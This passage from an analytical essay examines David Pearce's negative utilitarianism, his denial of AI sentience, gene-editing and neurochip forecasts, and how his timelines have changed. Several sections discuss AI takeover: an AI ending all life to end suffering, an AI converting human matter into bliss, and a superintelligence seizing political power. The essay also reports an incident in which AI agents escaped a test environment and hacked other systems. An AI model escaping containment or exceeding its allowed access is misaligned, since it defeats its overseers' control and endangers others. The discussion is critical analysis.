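A year later he compared the consequences of being wrong about digital minds. If people who believe in them are wrong, they will waste a few billion on the welfare of machines that feel nothing, whereas the result could be catastrophic if people like him are wrong and their view prevails. In other posts that year he wanted AI welfare funds diverted to creatures that can certainly suffer, although his comparison seems to support spending some money on AI welfare as insurance. He also said in those posts that Anthropic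 would do more good by taking meat off its staff menus than by protecting its chatbot from abuse.

Pearce objects that if people take precautions for chatbots, they may have to take them for plants too, and asks where it would stop. A reasonable answer is that precautions should depend on how likely the suffering is, how much there could be and how hard it is to prevent. People can copy software in enormous numbers, so even a small chance that it suffers could matter a great deal. Pearce also says that if he is wrong about binding, people have a duty to ensure that AIs can't suffer, but that others should take up that work.

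### If extinction would end suffering

Pearce's fear of war fits his view that only suffering matters in the end. The war he describes would kill hundreds of millions and leave billions alive, with the same genes and a damaged civilisation. By his standards that is worse than peace, since it adds suffering and delays the cure. It is also worse than a war that killed everyone, which would end suffering.

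He openly sympathizes with "extinctionists", who think that sentient life should end because it contains so much pain. "My heart and my head are at war," he wrote in 2026. He expects that later this century it will be technically possible to end suffering either by killing everything or by reprogramming the living world. He rejects the first option as politically unworkable, because evolution keeps producing creatures that love life, and he needs them as allies. Instead he urges people to uphold the sanctity of life. At a retreat in Mexico that year, he applied this rule to the scorpions in the villa, against which some other guests wanted to take "drastic measures".

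Pearce admits that his "indirect" negative utilitarianism, which tells people to respect life because doing so reduces suffering in the long run, collapses into the ordinary kind. His case against killing everyone depends on needing other people's support, so it wouldn't apply to a person or a sufficiently powerful machine that could end all life without help.

In 2026 Pearce proposed the Buddha's wish that all living things be free from suffering as a good goal for a superintelligence. In the same post he warned that an AI told simply to "end suffering" might choose "the most elegant solution", which is to end life. He prefers the gentler wording of phasing out *involuntary* suffering, but killing everyone painlessly would also achieve that. The instruction would have to forbid killing separately, and negative utilitarianism alone gives no lasting reason to do so.

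Pearce thinks the rival theory, classical utilitarianism, is no safer. It holds that people should produce the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. A machine that followed it strictly would look for the arrangement of matter that yields the most bliss. Human bodies are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so the machine would have reason to turn people, and everything else within reach, into something that produced more bliss. Pearce therefore calls the theory "inconsistent with long-term human survival". When Elon Musk suggested making AI as truthful and curious as possible, Pearce raised this problem and asked what would happen if such an AI discovered a better use for the matter in human beings.

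Pearce told Joy that negative utilitarianism is the less dangerous of the two in one respect, because it wouldn't oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation to create even more bliss. That is true only if the civilisation doesn't contain any suffering. He thinks the best argument against his ethics is that it seems to require destroying a paradise to prevent a single pinprick. Today's world contains far worse suffering than pinpricks, so a machine that followed his theory strictly would have a reason to destroy it now.

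He has suggested a compromise in which a small group of free, happy societies survives on Earth while AI fills the rest of the universe with pure bliss. He acknowledges that a strict classical utilitarian would see this as second best. A machine that insisted on the maximum would have no reason to spare the Earth.

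## How he expects humans and AI to combine, and what language models changed

If AI remains a tool, as Pearce expects, superintelligence has to come from people who use AI to improve themselves. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) described this co-evolution of humans and AI as a feedback loop.

### The biointelligence explosion

The loop starts with narrow AI, software for one kind of task. Someone feeds in genetic data, and the software simulates what a change to a gene would do. They adjust the change, run the simulation again, and eventually make the edit in an embryo or in their own cells. If the edit improves their thinking, they can write better software, which finds better edits. Pearce calls such people "recursively self-improving organic robots", borrowing the language MIRI uses for software. He thinks only a few would need to understand genetics in detail, because the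 rest could use user-friendly editing programs.

He illustrates the difficulties with an experiment on mice. The neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a brain receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but also seemed more sensitive to pain. A person who had the same edit might also want to edit a gene called SCN9A to reduce their sensitivity to pain, and that edit could have side effects too. With hundreds of genes, nobody could work through the combinations by hand, so Pearce wants AI to do it.

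The first half of the loop already works in plants. A news report quoted on HedWeb describes how scientists engineered tobacco to make five psychedelic drugs. The plants produced very little of one drug, so the scientists used AlphaFold3, an AI program that predicts protein shapes, to find out why an enzyme was underperforming. They then changed the enzyme and got 40 times as much of the drug.

Nobody has shown the second half of the loop, in which a person designs better AI because of an edit to their genes. It may also be unnecessary. The people who built AlphaFold3 had unedited genes, and if ordinary people or AI systems can keep improving the software, progress doesn't have to wait for enhanced humans. Pearce saw the problem in 2012, when he asked why self-improving zombies couldn't produce a biointelligence explosion of their own. He answered that full-spectrum superintelligence needs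 consciousness. But the loop only needs better gene-editing software, and writing that software doesn't obviously require consciousness.

### Neurochips and uploading

Pearce also expects people to have neurochips, brain implants that would give them direct access to AI. A person with one could draw on the AI's knowledge much as they draw on their own memory. All the experience would happen in the biological brain, not in the chip.

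Pearce thinks the brain is the only part of a person that cannot be replaced, whereas Kurzweil sees implants as a step towards uploading, which would make the original brain optional. Pearce says he would like an inorganic body to go with his brain. He expects digital copies of himself to answer almost any question as he would, but faster and more tidily, though he thinks they would not be conscious.

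He has suggested a way to check this. The Hogan sisters, Canadian twins joined at the head, have a bridge of tissue between their brains and seem to share some sensations. Pearce hopes that engineers will build a similar but removable bridge, first between two people and then between a person and a digital copy of a brain. He predicts that the person would find no mind at the other end. Finding one would refute him, but finding none might only mean that the bridge didn't work.

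Rejecting uploading creates a problem for Pearce's forecast. An uploaded mind could speed up as computers did, but installing a better chip doesn't make neurons faster. If a person has to understand and approve everything the chip proposes, the two together can go only as fast as the brain. Otherwise the chip is making the decisions, and it is hard to see why the person is the superintelligent one. Pearce's definition of superintelligence would still favour the person, but it doesn't determine who would be in control. He even mentions that some people might in future leave their thinking and decisions to AI and simply enjoy themselves.

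### Genes and implants in 2026

In June 2026, *Nature* reported what it called the first precise genome editing of human embryos. The scientists used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA and, unlike the standard CRISPR method, doesn't cut through both strands. *Nature* said the technique was far from ready for clinical use and reported fears of a rush to sell it. Pearce welcomed the news and said he looked forward to "a base-edited biosphere".

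This is progress after a long delay. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The outcry was so great that Pearce, in Pearce and Joy, described the reproductive revolution as stalled.

Precise gene editing is useful only if people know which genes to edit. There are some good candidates for pain, since people with two broken copies of the gene SCN9A feel none. In 2026 Pearce listed about a dozen genes that he thinks people could change to make unpleasant experience trivial. He conceded that many genes have several effects and that most traits depend on many genes.

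Some of his list looks weak, including SLC6A4, BDNF and COMT, which researchers once thought had a large influence on depression. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested common variants of 18 such genes in samples of up to about 440,000 people and found that, as a group, the genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes. A deliberate edit could still have a bigger effect than a natural variant, but that isn't a safe assumption.

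Intelligence is even harder to change genetically. Geneticists have linked it to a great many variants, each with a tiny effect, and know of no single change that would make a healthy person much cleverer. So the biology of 2026 supports Pearce's hopes for reducing pain more than his forecast of superintelligence.

Gene therapy for people already born has also advanced. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a base-editing therapy that scientists had designed in about six months for his particular mutation. But the treatment had to reach only his liver, which takes up such drugs easily. Reaching billions of neurons is much harder, and many genes that affect intelligence have their effect while the brain is still developing.

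Brain implants are further from what Pearce describes than headlines suggest. He shared a headline reporting that the first person with an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, now beats his friends at video games. The man is paralysed, and the implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about movement. It has 1,024 electrodes to record from a brain with billions of neurons. Other devices, such as cochlear implants for deaf people and stimulators for Parkinson's disease, send signals into the nervous system. They convey only sound or a pattern of pulses, and no implant can give someone an understanding of a subject such as chemistry.

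### 83 doublings in a generation

Pearce opened his 2012 paper by observing that genetic evolution is slow and AI progress is fast. He expected the gains from editing embryos to build up over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years".

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In November 2026 it reported that this "time horizon", mostly on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon would double about 83 times in a human generation of 25 years.

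This compares two speeds and is not a forecast, because a time horizon that started at one day would pass the age of the universe about halfway through a generation. But even if progress became ten times slower, the time horizon would double about eight times, growing more than 250-fold, before the first edited children were old enough to have children of their own.

Pearce answered in 2012 that adults would edit their own cells, so that improvements could build up within one lifetime. That would help, but testing would still be slow. A five-year trial would span nearly 17 doublings at METR's rate, and Pearce thinks proper trials of radical enhancement would take decades. He also expects ethics committees to block most of them, so he relies on "biohackers" who would experiment on themselves without permission. But someone who changes five genes and feels sharper can't tell which change was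 responsible, or whether any was. Skipping the trials saves time but loses much of the knowledge needed for the next round of edits.

Neurochips have a better chance of closing the gap because a person could install new software as soon as it came out. But then nearly all the improvement would come from the AI. People might share in the results, but this kind of co-evolution would be much less equal than the one Pearce described in 2012.

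### What moved and what did not

The table compares his views in the 2012 paper, the interview with Joy and the posts of 2026. The 2012 column may include later views. The paper's online text calls CRISPR gene editing a "gamechanger", but scientists first reported using CRISPR in human cells in 2013, so he has probably revised the text.

| | 2012 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ability | Narrow tools that help people edit genes | Astonishing, and soon better than he is at arguing for an end to suffering | Better than humans in most cognitive domains |
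| AI sentience | None | None | None on classical computers |
| AI takeover | Less likely than symbiosis | Yudkowsky is wrong | No "zombie coup" |
| Who becomes superintelligent | Enhanced biological descendants | Enhanced biological descendants | Enhanced biological descendants |
| Time needed to end suffering | Centuries or more for inherited changes | At least several centuries | Perhaps decades technically, but probably centuries |

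In 2022 he gave Sosis the same estimate of a few centuries. He recalls joking that year that humanity's only historical role was to provide training data for AI. In his 2024 slides, he still classed even artificial superintelligence as a zombie.

His estimate of what AI can do has changed most. In 2026 he wrote that he had been "completely blindsided by the transformer revolution" (the transformer is the design behind modern language models). He now thinks AI might work out which combinations of genes would give people lifelong well-being, much as AlphaFold predicted the structures of proteins. That led him to ask whether humanity could end suffering within decades, rather than the hundreds of years his 1995 manifesto had allowed.

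Pearce has also changed his mind about AI's role, without drawing attention to it. In 2012 he wrote that biological humanity would be the "driving force" of the intelligence explosion. In 2026 he wanted to hand as much of the work as possible to AI, partly because thinking about the scale of suffering makes him feel helpless, and AI wouldn't have that problem. He would have it design genomes, drugs and cultured meat, and argue for the abolitionist project in every language. He has also considered "cosmic rescue missions" to end suffering on other worlds and asks what AI might do there, but has no plan for it.

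His views on machine consciousness and on who will become superintelligent have not changed. When Musk predicted that AI would beat humans in every field by 2028, Pearce flatly disagreed. Pearce says that AI outperforms people in most cognitive domains, but also that most cognitive problems are beyond it. He reconciles these claims by counting the unexplored varieties of conscious experience, of which he believes there are billions, as problems to solve.

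Pearce sometimes wonders whether he has been concentrating on the wrong question. After losing his Facebook account, he wrote that his interest in AI safety had only truly awakened that year. He compared himself to someone who had worried about whether chess computers could solve the binding problem, and then Deep Blue and Stockfish came along.

### Politics and the interview with Dan Faggella

Pearce says politics is the main obstacle to ending suffering within decades. He told Joy that unless all prospective parents accept gene editing, the genes for suffering will keep spreading. In 2026 he put the price of happiness at a few thousand dollars, but said politics still made depression-resistant babies science fiction. Faster AI doesn't remove that obstacle, because even a perfect design for a happier child is useless if the law forbids it or parents don't want it.

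He faced the problem again that year after an interview with Dan Faggella, whose show *The Trajectory* explores what kind of intelligence would be a "worthy successor" to humanity. Pearce's candidates were again humanity's enhanced descendants. In his reply to Faggella, he agreed that the future will be alien beyond human understanding. But he compared that future to chess, in which a program may find moves no human would consider, but every move is still legal. Similarly, he thinks future minds may be happy about things we can't imagine, but happiness will still be what makes them valuable.

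He also asked whether a compassionate superintelligence would seize political power or work with the people who already have it. His forecast depends on the answer. If AI works with existing governments, it has to persuade billions of people, which Pearce has good reason to expect will take a long time. If it overrules them, suffering might end sooner, but that would require the takeover he says won't happen. He doubts that even a superintelligence could skip slow clinical trials, and he called it "wishful thinking" to expect that its arrival would soon close the slaughterhouses.

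### The Hugging Face post

Pearce reconsidered his timelines, at least briefly, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems. In a reply to a friend, he asked whether "digital zombies" could soon extinguish sentient life. He deleted some of his thoughts, said that maybe he should update his timelines, and then wrote that Darwinian life probably still had centuries to run.

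He gave "technical reasons" for expecting sentience to last for aeons, and they appear to be the familiar ones about consciousness. But the agents didn't need to be conscious to get out. The incident tested whether people could contain a capable system, which his theory of binding doesn't address. He was right to consider changing his timelines, but he should have said more about why he didn't.

In another post that year, he wrote that if he is wrong and MIRI is right, the problem of suffering "may be fixed much sooner than I anticipate". He had made the same grim point to Joy. It assumes that he is right about machine consciousness, because if he were wrong about both takeover and binding, the machines that replaced us might suffer.

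### What could change the forecast

Nothing an AI says or does would persuade Pearce that it is conscious. If it claims to be, he attributes the claim to its training texts. When the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey reported signs of introspection in language models, Pearce replied that future versions of Claude might develop a richer "zombie functional counterpart" of introspection than humans have. His position is consistent, because his theory is about physics and he wants a physical test. But it also means he can stay confident about machine consciousness however much AI advances, so the fact that he has done so since 2012 is no evidence that he was right.

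Other parts of his forecast are easier to test. An implant that gave its user real expertise would support it, as would a genetic edit that made healthy adults better at research. He made one prediction with a rough date, that anyone could cheaply buy a kit for changing their genes by the end of the "next decade". If he wrote that in 2012, the prediction runs to about 2030. Hobbyists can already buy kits for editing bacteria, but not for improving their own brains.

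The loop would be in doubt if AI kept improving quickly and human intelligence did not. Suppose an AI system designed a safe, suffering-resistant genome without help from enhanced humans, and parents chose to use it. Pearce would have the result he has wanted since 1995, but he would have been wrong about who had to become superintelligent first.
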